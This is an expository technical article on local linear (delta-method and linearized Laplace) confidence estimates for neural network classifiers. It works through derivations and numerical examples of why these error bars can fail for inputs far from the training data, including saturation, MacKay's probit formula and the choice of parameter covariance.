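# When local linear confidence estimates break down for inputs far from training data

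## What a local linear confidence estimate is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike the examples, but it gives no error bar. A local linear confidence estimate adds one with little computation. It treats the weights as uncertain, approximates the network by a function that is linear in the weights, and calculates how much the output would change if the weights varied within their uncertainty. Statisticians call this the delta method. In machine learning, it is the central step of linearized Laplace approximations, which add error bars to a network after training.

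Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network classifiers*, use driving as an example. A pedestrian may be standing in front of the car even when the network rates some harmless object as more likely, so the small probabilities must be accurate too. An engineer combining the network's output with data from other sensors also needs to know how uncertain that output is.

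### Weights, logits and confidence

Most of the work on these estimates concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. We write f(x; w) for the output at input x with weights w. For each class, the network computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's confidence is the probability of its top class, here 0.67. With only two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability.

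Training adjusts the weights to make the correct classes of the training examples probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data that each weight is near zero. The trained weights, written as the vector ŵ, are then the most probable weights given the data and the prior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Most networks have more weights than training examples, so many other weight vectors would fit the data about as well, and they may give different predictions for an input unlike any of the examples.

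### Kinds of uncertainty, and how to test an estimate

Disagreement of that sort is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, if a scrawled digit could be a 4 or a 9, collecting more scrawls like it will not settle which it is. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the distinction is a modeling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the class of models and the input features. A local linear estimate measures only the part of epistemic uncertainty that can be expressed as uncertainty about the weights.

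Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Researchers call them near OOD if they resemble the training data and far OOD if they do not, though there is no sharp border between the two. For example, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and cats. For a classifier trained on it, researchers commonly use the other everyday objects in CIFAR-100 as near OOD inputs and the house numbers in SVHN as far OOD inputs.

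Calibration is one of two tests that recur in this literature. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the inputs to which it gives 0.8. Researchers commonly sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which gives the expected calibration error. Calibration on ordinary test data does not carry over to other data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a classifier calibrated after training can still be confidently wrong when the data distribution shifts.

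The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the score is the width of an error bar and the positive cases are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the OOD input has the wider bar in nine out of ten random pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every error bar by ten would leave it unchanged, even though the bars would then be useless for judging the size of the errors.

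### The derivation

Take one output of the network, for instance one logit, at a fixed input x.

The first step expands that output around the trained weights and keeps only the linear term:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + g(x)'(w − ŵ)

Here g(x) is the parameter gradient, the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at ŵ. The prime marks the transpose, so the last term is a sum of products, one for each weight.

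The second step assumes a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centered at ŵ with covariance S. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries hold the covariances between weights. S usually comes from the Laplace approximation, which expands the logarithm of the weights' probability to second order around its peak. The result is a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature at the peak, so weights that the data determine precisely get a small variance. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out that the Gaussian shape results from cutting off the expansion. It is not evidence that the true distribution of plausible weights is Gaussian, and that distribution may well have several peaks.

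The third step is arithmetic. In the linear approximation the output differs from f(x; ŵ) by g(x)'(w − ŵ). This has mean zero, and its variance is the average of g(x)'(w − ŵ)(w − ŵ)'g(x). Since g(x) does not depend on w, it comes out of the average, and the average of (w − ŵ)(w − ŵ)' is S by definition. Hence

variance of f(x; w) ≈ g(x)'S g(x)

and the error bar is its square root. Suppose a network has two weights, with gradient (1, 3) at some input, variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and no correlation. The variance of the output is 1 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.13, for an error bar of 0.36. The better-known weight contributes more than the other, because the output is three times as sensitive to it. If errors in the two weights tend to cancel, with a covariance of −0.015, the variance drops to 0.04 and the error bar to 0.2. So the off-diagonal entries of S can matter as much as the diagonal.

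When a network has several outputs, their gradients form the rows of a matrix J(x), and J(x)SJ(x)' is the joint covariance of the logits. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) still states the estimate in this form, with f(x; ŵ) as its mean. To get probabilities, Malmström and colleagues draw logits from this Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. With ten classes, each draw consists of ten numbers, whereas sampling the weights directly would mean drawing every weight and running the network again each time.

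They tried this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, treating only the 4,450 weights in the networks' last layers as uncertain. The calibration error was higher than with the plain softmax, at 1.24 against 1.08 on MNIST and 2.14 against 1.33 on CIFAR-10. (Their formula weights the bins in an unusual way and can exceed 1, so only the comparison is informative.) When they multiplied S by a factor fitted to validation data, the errors fell to 0.82 on MNIST and 0.54 on CIFAR-10, the lowest of the six methods they compared. The test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so the experiment shows that a rescaled estimate can work on inputs similar to the training data, but not whether it works on inputs far from them.

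### A straight line, where the estimate is exact

For a fitted line y = a + bx, the formula requires no approximation because the output is already linear in the weights a and b. The gradient with respect to these weights is (1, x).

Let there be five observations, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and no prior preference about a and b. Least squares theory then makes the distribution of the weights exactly Gaussian, with variance 1/5 for the intercept, 1/10 for the slope and no correlation. The variance of the fitted line at x is therefore

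g(x)'S g(x) = 0.2 + 0.1x²

The error bar is 0.45 in the middle of the data, 0.77 at their edge and 3.2 at x = 10. It widens because a small error in the slope shifts the prediction more as x moves away from the middle of the data. This uncertainty is all epistemic, so ten times as many observations at the same positions would divide the variance by ten. A new observation would also have its own noise, so an error bar for the observation itself needs a further variance of 1, which no amount of data removes. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same two terms in linearized Laplace for regression.

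The example also shows a weakness unrelated to linearization. Suppose the true relation is slightly curved, y = x + 0.1x². The fitted line, averaged over the noise, is then y = 0.2 + x.

| x | Error bar of the line | True value | Fitted line | Miss, in error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 20 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1,100 | 100.2 | 31.6 |

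Within the range of the data, noise hides the bend in the true function. At x = 100 the fitted line is off by more than thirty error bars, even though the formula computes the line's variance correctly. That variance includes only the uncertainty about which line fits the data, not the error from fitting a line to a curved function.

### From propagation of error to neural networks

The formula is much older than neural networks. It grew out of propagation of error, the rule experimenters use to work out the uncertainty of a quantity calculated from uncertain measurements. Its origin as a statistical method is disputed. Ver Hoef (2012), in *Who Invented the Delta Method?*, credited a note that Robert Dorfman published in an obscure journal in 1938. But Joseph Doob had written of the "well-known δ-method" in 1935, citing earlier work by T. L. Kelley and Sewall Wright. *Dawn of the δ-method*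 (2016) describes Doob's theorem as plausibly the first formal justification. According to *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results* (2023), nobody seems to know for certain when the first paper appeared.

The modern theorem, as given in Stanford's lecture slides *Delta method*, applies when an estimate converges to the true parameter at some rate and its error, scaled up at that rate, converges to a fixed distribution. The scaled error of any smooth function of the estimate then converges to the same distribution multiplied by the function's derivative. The linear approximation becomes exact as the uncertainty about the parameter shrinks to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound the error for a given amount of uncertainty. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Malmström and colleagues invoke, similarly justifies the Gaussian over the weights, but it requires that the information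 in the data grow without limit and that the true model be among those considered. A network with more weights than examples is far from the conditions of either theorem, so its error bars need to be checked by other means.

John Denker and Yann LeCun applied the calculation to neural networks in 1990. *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* uses a second-order expansion of the loss to find the range of weights consistent with the training data, then calculates how sensitive the output is to the weights. Its variance formula sums, over all weights, the squared gradient divided by the curvature of the loss, which is g(x)'S g(x) with a diagonal S. David MacKay made the idea part of a full Bayesian treatment. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) derives error bars for the weights and the output. For classifiers, MacKay argued in *The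 Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992) for averaging the output over the plausible weights. This makes the trained network's probabilities less extreme, and it improved performance in his demonstration.

### The expansion runs over the weights

A linearized network approximates the original network as a linear function of its weights, around their trained values. The literature often warns that this approximation is unreliable far from the training data. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, for instance, lists points far from the data among the places where it can be poor. The warning is correct but incomplete, and it can lead readers to wrongly picture a tangent to the network's curve over the input axis, which touches the curve near the training points and separates from it as x moves away.

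The estimate differentiates the network with respect to its weights, "holding the input I fixed", as Denker and LeCun put it, so it does not rely on a tangent in input space. It computes a new gradient at every test input. At w = ŵ, the linear expansion matches the network exactly for every x. The length of the step is the distance from ŵ to another plausible weight vector. S sets the typical length before a test input is chosen, so an unusual input does not make the step longer.

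To leading order, the expansion omits ½(w − ŵ)'H(x)(w − ŵ), where H(x) holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Distance can make this term important only by changing H(x) relative to g(x), and whether it does depends on the function. For example, a network with a single ReLU hidden unit, which passes positive signals through and blocks negative ones, has output abx when x and the weights a and b are positive. If a and b are independent, each with mean 1 and an error bar of 0.1, the linear estimate of the output's error bar is 0.1414x and the exact value is 0.1418x. The estimate is therefore about a quarter of a percent too small at every positive x, even x = 1,000,000.

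Now suppose the output is sin(wx), with w = 1 and an error bar of 0.01. At x = 1 the linear estimate is very accurate. At x = 1,000 the same uncertainty about w shifts the argument of the sine by about 10, which is more than a full period. The formula then gives an error bar of 5.6, although the output always lies between −1 and 1 and its true spread is about 0.7. The first derivative with respect to w grows with x and the second with x², so the linear approximation fails even though the step in w is as small as before.

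Distance from the training data affects the width of the error bar only through the gradient and the covariance S. Training data leave some directions in weight space poorly determined, and S is large along them, so an input whose gradient points in one of those directions gets a wide bar. Malmström and colleagues note that S stays constant after training, while the covariance of the logits varies with the input and is small where the training data are dense and sometimes quite large far from them. In their example, two digit images have similar estimated probabilities for 7 and 9, but the logits of one are clearly more uncertain. However, the formula does not guarantee that the bar widens far from the data. If a distant input leaves most ReLU units inactive, the weights feeding those units have zero gradient, and the bar can be narrow however unusual the input is.

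### Five places where error enters

- A classifier's user wants a probability, and the sigmoid or softmax bends and flattens whatever spread the logits have.
- The covariance S depends on an approximate curvature, usually the Gauss-Newton matrix (built from parameter gradients alone), and on an assumed prior precision (the strength of the pull toward zero), and a mistake in either goes straight into g(x)'S g(x).
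- The same Gaussian over the weights yields different predictions when it passes through the linear expansion and when it passes through the original network, a choice that *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) sets out side by side.
- The linear expansion drops the network's curvature in the weights, which matters wherever H(x) is large enough, compared with g(x), for plausible changes in the weights to bend the output.
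- Bias, the error that all the plausible weight vectors share, as all the straight lines did at x = 100, contributes nothing to any variance.

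## Choosing what to linearize: the probability or the logit

The linear approximation can apply to either a classifier's logits or its probabilities. Linearizing the logit and then converting its uncertainty into a probability is safer, though it takes one more calculation. Linearizing the probability directly gives an error bar on the number the user reads, but that error bar shrinks toward zero for the inputs on which the network is most confident, which can include inputs unlike anything in the training data.

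### Saturation

With two classes, the sigmoid turns the logit z into a probability p, and its slope at z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the logit. The delta method then gives

error bar of p ≈ p(1 − p)√v, where v = g(x)'S g(x) is the variance of the logit

The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, 0.0099 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. This flattening is called saturation. The slope shrinks exponentially as the logit grows, so an input with a very uncertain logit can still get a tiny error bar on its probability. Scores built on the gradient of a language model's token probabilities contain the same factor.

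Suppose the logit has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. The sigmoid of 6 is 0.998 and its slope there is 0.0025, so linearizing the probability gives an error bar of 0.01. Yet a logit of 2, one standard deviation below the mean, corresponds to a probability of 0.88. There is also a 7% chance that the logit is negative, which would make the other class more likely.

Numerical integration gives the actual mean and standard deviation. A sum over logits one unit apart from −14 to 26 is enough, with the sigmoid's value at each logit weighted by the Gaussian density there. The mean is 0.914 and the standard deviation is 0.207, about 21 times the linearized error bar. The same sum applied to the tangent line, 0.998 + 0.0025(z − 6), gives 0.998 and 0.01. So the delta method computes the tangent's spread correctly, but the tangent approximates the sigmoid poorly over such a wide range of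 logits.

The next table repeats the calculation for other mean logits, keeping the standard deviation at 4. The last column uses a formula from MacKay, derived below.

| Mean logit | Linearizing the probability | Integrating over the logit | Mean by MacKay's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 ± 1.00 | 0.500 ± 0.40 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 ± 0.42 | 0.676 ± 0.37 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.982 ± 0.071 | 0.819 ± 0.30 | 0.815 |
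| 6 | 0.998 ± 0.0099 | 0.914 ± 0.21 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.99995 ± 0.00018 | 0.988 ± 0.07 | 0.976 |

The linearized error bar is too wide in the first row, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. In the second row the bar is about right, but only because it is passing from too wide to too narrow. By the last row it is more than 350 times too narrow.

An interval summarizes a lopsided distribution better than a standard deviation does. For a logit with mean 6 and standard deviation 4, the central 95% interval runs from −1.84 to 13.84. Passing both ends through the sigmoid gives a probability interval of 0.14 to 0.999999. Linearizing the probability instead gives 0.978 to 1.017, which extends past 1.

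The difference matters most for decisions that depend on small probabilities. Malmström and colleagues estimate risk as the share of draws from the logits' distribution in which a class's probability exceeds a threshold. In the example with mean 6, the other class has a probability above 0.1 in 17% of draws. If the probability is linearized instead, 0.1 is almost ten error bars above the estimate, so the other class would practically never exceed it.

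The logit's standard deviation makes it easy to tell when to expect this error. For an input the model classifies confidently, the linearized error bar is about 5% too small when that standard deviation is 0.25, 17% too small when it is 0.5, and less than half the correct size when it is 1.

Linearizing the logit still ignores any curvature of the logit in the weights. In the common case where only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain, there is no such curvature, because the logit is exactly linear in those weights (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021, *Laplace Redux*). The probability is nonlinear in them, so linearizing it would introduce an error that linearizing the logit avoids.

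### MacKay's probit formula

The mean probability is an integral of the sigmoid against a Gaussian, and it has no exact closed form. MacKay proposed a simple approximation. Its derivation relies on the sigmoid's resemblance to the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ, also called the probit function.

The first step is to replace the sigmoid with Φ(λz) and choose λ so that the two curves have the same slope at zero. The sigmoid's slope there is 1/4 and the slope of Φ(λz) is λ/√(2π), so λ² = π/8.

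The second step solves the integral for Φ. By definition, Φ(λz) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable u falls below λz. Averaging over z, which has mean m and variance v, gives the probability that u − λz is negative. This difference is Gaussian, with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so the integral equals Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)).

The third step turns Φ back into a sigmoid, using the same resemblance in reverse:

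mean probability ≈ sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8))

In the example, v is 16, so the divisor is √(1 + 2π) = 2.70. This reduces the logit from 6 to 2.22, which gives a probability of 0.902.

The approximation gives 0.902 instead of the integrated value of 0.914 because Φ and the sigmoid agree near zero, but Φ approaches 1 faster. Replacing the sigmoid with Φ inside the integral therefore raises the answer slightly, to 0.918. Turning Φ back into a sigmoid at 2.22 then lowers it by more, to 0.902. The resulting error of 0.012 is small compared with the 0.084 by which the plain sigmoid overstates the mean.

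The formula shrinks the logit toward zero without changing its sign, so with two classes it leaves every decision at the 0.5 threshold unchanged. If the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow in proportion as an input moves away from the training data, the predicted probability levels off below 1.

The variance of the probability is about q(1 − q)(1 − 1/√(1 + πv/8)), where q is the approximate mean probability. The formula follows from an approximation that *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) takes from earlier work. In the example, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.24, which is about 14% too large.

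Adding a second-order term to the expansion of the probability does not make it reliable when the logit has a standard deviation of 4. Daxberger and colleagues list this expansion among the options for the softmax. For two classes, the added term is half the sigmoid's second derivative times the logit variance v. With a mean logit of 6, it lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.978, less than a quarter of the way to the correct value of 0.914. With a mean logit of 2, it lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.24, although the correct value is 0.68, and so reverses the decision. Like the slope, the second-order term describes the sigmoid only near the mean logit, and a standard deviation of 4 reaches far beyond the region where that description is accurate.

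### More than two classes

With many classes, the most direct method is to sample the logits and average the resulting probabilities, as Malmström and colleagues do. This adds only sampling noise to the errors already in the Gaussian, and the noise falls with the square root of the number of draws. For a probability with a standard deviation of 0.207, the standard error of the mean is 0.065 with ten draws and 0.0065 with a thousand.

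Sampling logits adds little computation when the number of classes is modest. Mucsányi and colleagues report that drawing a thousand logit vectors adds about 7% to the running time of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Daxberger and colleagues found sampling about 20% slower than a closed formula in their setup. But the joint covariance of C logits has C² entries, and factorizing it, which sampling requires, takes on the order of C³ operations. ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, requires a million entries per input. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require ten billion, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

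The extended probit formula avoids sampling by dividing each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that logit's variance, and then applying the softmax. The computation grows only linearly with the number of classes. *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) derives the formula by writing the softmax in terms of differences between logits, dropping the correlations between them, and applying the two-class formula to each difference. A further approximation gives each logit a separate divisor.

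These steps can change the answer substantially. If two classes have independent logits with means 6 and 0 and variance 8 each, the difference has mean 6 and variance 16, as in the running example, so the correct probability for the first class is still 0.914. The extended formula divides both mean logits by 2.04 and gives 0.950. It would also give 0.950 if the two logits were perfectly correlated, but their difference would then be certain and the correct probability would be 0.998.

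A second problem appears when the variances differ. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the result of the extended formula. With variances of 16 and 0, the formula gives the first class a probability of 0.902 for logits of 6 and 0, but 0.017 for logits of 16 and 10, even though both pairs have the same softmax. Such a large common offset may be rare in practice, but subtracting the average logit first removes it and takes little computation.

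Despite these defects, Daxberger and colleagues found that the formula consistently performed at least as well as sampling the logits, and they made it the default in their software library. One likely reason is that users tune the prior precision on validation data, which can compensate for part of the formula's error. This tuning does not compensate for the error on inputs whose logits have different variances and correlations from those on the validation data.

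Another closed formula, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes and equal variances, the Dirichlet's mean is the plain softmax probability, 0.998 in the example, so the bridge makes no correction. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the bridge's predictions as much worse than those from sampling.

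They propose changing the network instead, so that each class gets its own sigmoid and the results are divided by their sum to add up to 1. MacKay's formula then applies to each class separately. The division adds an error that is zero when the sum of the sigmoids is constant, and they prove that the error from the probit step does not grow with the number of classes. Averaging each class's term separately before dividing works badly with an ordinary softmax, where it amounts to adding half of each logit's variance to its mean. If all the uncertainty in the example were in the top logit, its probability would rise from 0.998 to 0.999999.

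On ImageNet, with a Laplace approximation over the last layer, the closed-form formula had an expected calibration error of 0.010. Sampling from the same network gave 0.015 with a thousand draws and 0.017 with ten. But the network has to be trained with the new output, and the researchers trained each version for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The method also ignores correlations between classes. Three scores computed from the network with sigmoids performed about equally at telling slightly corrupted images from clean ones, with AUROCs between 0.632 and 0.639.

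### Zero derivatives and the Wald test

Statisticians knew of related failures of the delta method long before neural networks. The simplest occurs when the first derivative is zero. Suppose an estimate t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the quantity of interest is t². The derivative of t² at 0 is 0, so the delta method gives an error bar of 0. In fact, t² has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.014.

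When the first derivative is zero, the remedy is to keep the second-order term. For a function h of a Gaussian estimate with variance s², the variance becomes h'²s² + ½h''²s⁴, with both derivatives taken at the mean. This is exact when h is the square, since a quadratic has no higher-order terms. The second-order term also helps when the first derivative is small. For the square with s = 0.1 and a mean of 0.05, the first-order error bar is 0.010 and the exact one is 0.017. The first derivatives can vanish in a neural network when its output contains a product of two weights and training has driven both to zero, because the derivative of the product with respect to each weight is the other weight.

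The remedy helps much less with a saturated sigmoid, because the second derivative shrinks along with the first. In the example with mean 6 and standard deviation 4, it raises the error bar from 0.010 to 0.029, which is still only a seventh of the true value.

Linearizing the logit does not remove every effect of saturation either. The Wald statistic, which regression software routinely reports, is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a larger value should mean stronger evidence of an effect. Hauck and Donner showed in 1977 that in logistic regression the statistic can fall toward zero as the estimated effect grows. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) analyzes their example, which has two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 25 people have some outcome. The effect is the log odds ratio, which is the difference between the two groups' logits. The table shows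 how the Wald statistic changes with the number of people in the second group who have the outcome. For comparison, the last column gives the square root of the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the data with the effect than without it.

| Second group, out of 100 | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Wald statistic | Root of likelihood ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
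| 50 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 75 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 91 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 99 | 5.69 | 1.03 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The Wald statistic peaks at 91 people out of 100 and then falls, so 99 looks like weaker evidence than 75. Yee proves that the likelihood ratio statistic must keep rising.

The factor p(1 − p) is again responsible, but it acts in the opposite direction. The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the estimate, and each observation adds p(1 − p) to that curvature. As the fitted probability approaches 1, the curvature approaches zero and the standard error grows. The data are consistent with very high logits, but they rule out low ones much more firmly than a symmetric error bar implies.

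Yee notes that the effect can also appear when the inputs almost separate the classes, which is more likely in regressions with many unnecessary variables. Large neural networks often separate their training data completely. The factor p(1 − p) also weights each training example in the curvature matrix that Malmström and colleagues invert to get the covariance S. Linearizing the logit therefore removes p(1 − p) from the last step of the calculation but leaves it in S.

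### An experiment with linearized probabilities

Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, linearized the softmax probabilities themselves. They used two small convolutional networks and treated all the weights as uncertain. The MNIST network had 93,322 weights and classified 98% of the test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network had 122,570 weights and classified 69% correctly.

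A full covariance matrix for the MNIST network would have almost nine billion entries. To avoid storing it, the researchers worked with the curvature matrix whose inverse gives S. Each eigenvalue of the curvature matrix measures how tightly the data and the penalty on large weights constrain the weights along one direction. The researchers computed only the K largest eigenvalues, with K = 1,500 for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The penalty adds a fixed amount, 0.01 in their setup, to every eigenvalue, so the remaining eigenvalues should lie between 0.01 and the smallest one computed.

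This gives a bound on the error. Suppose the smallest computed eigenvalue is 0.02. The remaining eigenvalues then lie between 0.01 and 0.02, and the variance in each remaining direction is proportional to the inverse of its eigenvalue, which is between 50 and 100. The method uses the midpoint, 75, so it is off by at most 25. Weighting this maximum error by the part of the gradient that lies in the remaining directions bounds the error in the variance of each probability. The bound is zero when the smallest computed eigenvalue is 0.01.

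The bound covers only the error from the shortcut used to compute the covariance, not the error from linearizing the softmax or the network. The error bar can therefore be twenty times too small even when the bound is zero. The researchers also warn that the method uses only the curvature around the trained weights and ignores uncertainty outside that region.

The results show saturation, with error bars that are widest at intermediate probabilities and narrow near 0 and 1. The paper attributes this pattern to the factor p(1 − p) in the slope of the softmax. Misclassified images had wider error bars on average than correctly classified ones, which suggests that the bars contain some information beyond the predicted class.

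The only out-of-distribution evidence is a single image shown to the MNIST network. Its uncertainty score, which combines the error bars of all ten classes, was higher than that of any training image. Much of the score came from directions in weight space that hardly matter for ordinary images, so a version that kept only the computed eigenvalues understated it. This is a good reason to keep those directions. However, one image is weak evidence about distant inputs in general, especially those that the network classifies with near certainty. As the top probability approaches 1, every slope of the softmax approaches zero, and the score tends to do the same.

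### Agreement with the bootstrap

The same team then checked the delta method against the bootstrap in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (2021). The bootstrap resamples the training set with replacement many times, trains a network on each sample, and takes the standard deviation of the networks' predictions as the error bar. The team trained 100 such networks per dataset and regressed the bootstrap's error bars on those of the delta method, over all test images and classes.

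The squared correlation between the delta method's error bars and the bootstrap's was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. But the delta method's error bars were wider than the bootstrap's on MNIST and narrower on CIFAR-10, so no single correction factor would fix both.

The delta method was also faster overall than a bootstrap of 50 networks, by a factor of 4.6 on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10. It saved time only in the preparation. To compute the error bars for the MNIST test images, the delta method took 97 seconds and the bootstrap took 3 seconds. At those rates, the bootstrap would be faster overall after about 1.3 million images.

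Neither a high AUROC nor a strong correlation between two methods shows that their error bars are the right size. In the earlier MNIST experiments by Nilsen and colleagues, two ways of computing the covariance gave error bars with a squared correlation of 0.998, although one set was about 22% wider than the other.

Saturation may also explain some of the agreement with the bootstrap. For an ordinary digit, most of the ten class probabilities are close to zero, and both methods almost automatically give those probabilities small error bars.

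Nilsen and colleagues used only the ordinary test sets for this comparison, so it does not extend to inputs far from the training data. Even if the two methods agreed on such inputs, that would not show that their error bars are reliable. If all 100 bootstrap networks gave a strange image the same wrong class with a probability near 1, their spread and the linearized error bar would both be close to zero.

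## Choosing the parameter covariance

Most ways of computing the parameter covariance S give similar error bars for inputs that resemble the training data, but they can disagree completely for unfamiliar inputs. The model's output for an unfamiliar input may depend on combinations of weights that the training data never constrained, and the variance S assigns to those combinations is only an assumption. Some methods assume the prior variance, and others assume zero.

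### Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

Taken literally, the Laplace approximation gets S by inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. But training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, and its inverse would assign negative variance to some directions in weight space.

Most methods therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix. For regression with noise variance σ² and the same prior for every weight, the version in Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, becomes

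inverse of S = (1/σ²) Σ g(xₙ)g(xₙ)' + αI

The sum runs over the training inputs, α is the prior precision and I is the identity matrix. In a binary classifier, each example's weight is p(1 − p) instead of 1/σ². Every term in the sum is a weighted outer product of a gradient with itself, so the sum has no negative eigenvalues.

The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the part of the Hessian that multiplies each example's residual (the gap between label and prediction) by the second derivatives of the network's output. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) argues that this part is close to zero after training because the residuals are. This argument works for a regression network that fits its data closely, but it is less convincing for a classifier, because the Gauss-Newton matrix weights each example by p(1 − p),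 which shrinks together with the residual. When the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01 and the weight is 0.0099. The paper also states that the omitted part is exactly zero for ReLU networks, but this holds only for weights within the same layer. For example, a ReLU network with output abx, where a and b are weights in different layers, has a mixed second derivative of x with respect to a and b.

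The Fisher information matrix is the outer product of the gradient of a label's log-probability with itself, averaged over labels drawn from the network's predictions. For squared error and the usual softmax loss, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix without the prior. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the training labels instead, which weights each example by its squared residual. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, that weight is 0.0001, compared with 0.0099 in the Fisher matrix. If the network fits all its training labels this well, the empirical Fisher underestimates how informative the data are by a factor of about a hundred.

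### Two weights, one of them unconstrained

A simple case is a regression network with two weights, noise variance 1, prior precision 1 and 100 training examples. The parameter gradient for each example has length 1 and points along the first axis. The diagonal entries of the inverse of S are then 100 + 1 = 101 for the first weight and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second.

A test input whose gradient has length 1 and points along the first axis has a variance of 1/101, or 0.0099. If the gradient points along the second axis, the variance is 1, and all of it comes from the prior. Ten times as many examples of the same kind would reduce the first variance to 0.001 and leave the second at 1. For a gradient between the axes, such as (0.6, 0.8), the variance is 0.36 × 0.0099 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.64, and more than 99% of it comes from the unconstrained weight.

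Lowering the prior precision to 0.1 raises the variance along the second axis from 1 to 10, but along the first axis only from 0.00990 to 0.00999. The error bar for an unfamiliar input therefore depends on the prior precision, which hardly affects the error bars for familiar inputs.

In a classifier, the contrast between the two axes can be much weaker. If the network gives every training label a probability of 0.99, the 100 examples together add only 0.99 to the precision along the first axis. With a prior precision of 1, the variance is 0.50 along the first axis and 1 along the second. So a classifier that is nearly certain of all its training labels can have a covariance close to the prior's in every direction, unless the prior precision is also small.

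### Setting the prior precision

The penalty that training places on large weights already implies a prior precision. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) found that a value close to the weight decay, which is the strength of that penalty, worked well on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The conversion depends on how the training code scales the loss. If the code averages the loss over 50,000 examples and adds 0.0001 times half the squared length of the weight vector, the prior precision is 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5. However, engineers choose the penalty to make the network accurate, so it may not match what they would believe about an unconstrained weight.

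Another method is to try several values and keep the one that gives the best probabilities on validation data. If the validation data resemble the training data, they contain little information about which value works best for unfamiliar inputs. In the two-axis example, a tenfold change in the prior precision changes the familiar variance by 1%, which is too small to detect with any realistic validation set.

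MacKay's evidence framework chooses the prior precision α that makes the training data most probable, averaged over the weights, so it needs no validation data. In the Laplace approximation, this gives α = γ/|ŵ|², where |ŵ|² is the squared length of the trained weight vector and γ is the effective number of weights that the data determine. Each direction in weight space adds λ/(λ + α) to γ, where λ is the precision that the data supply in that direction, so a direction that the data don't constrain adds nothing.

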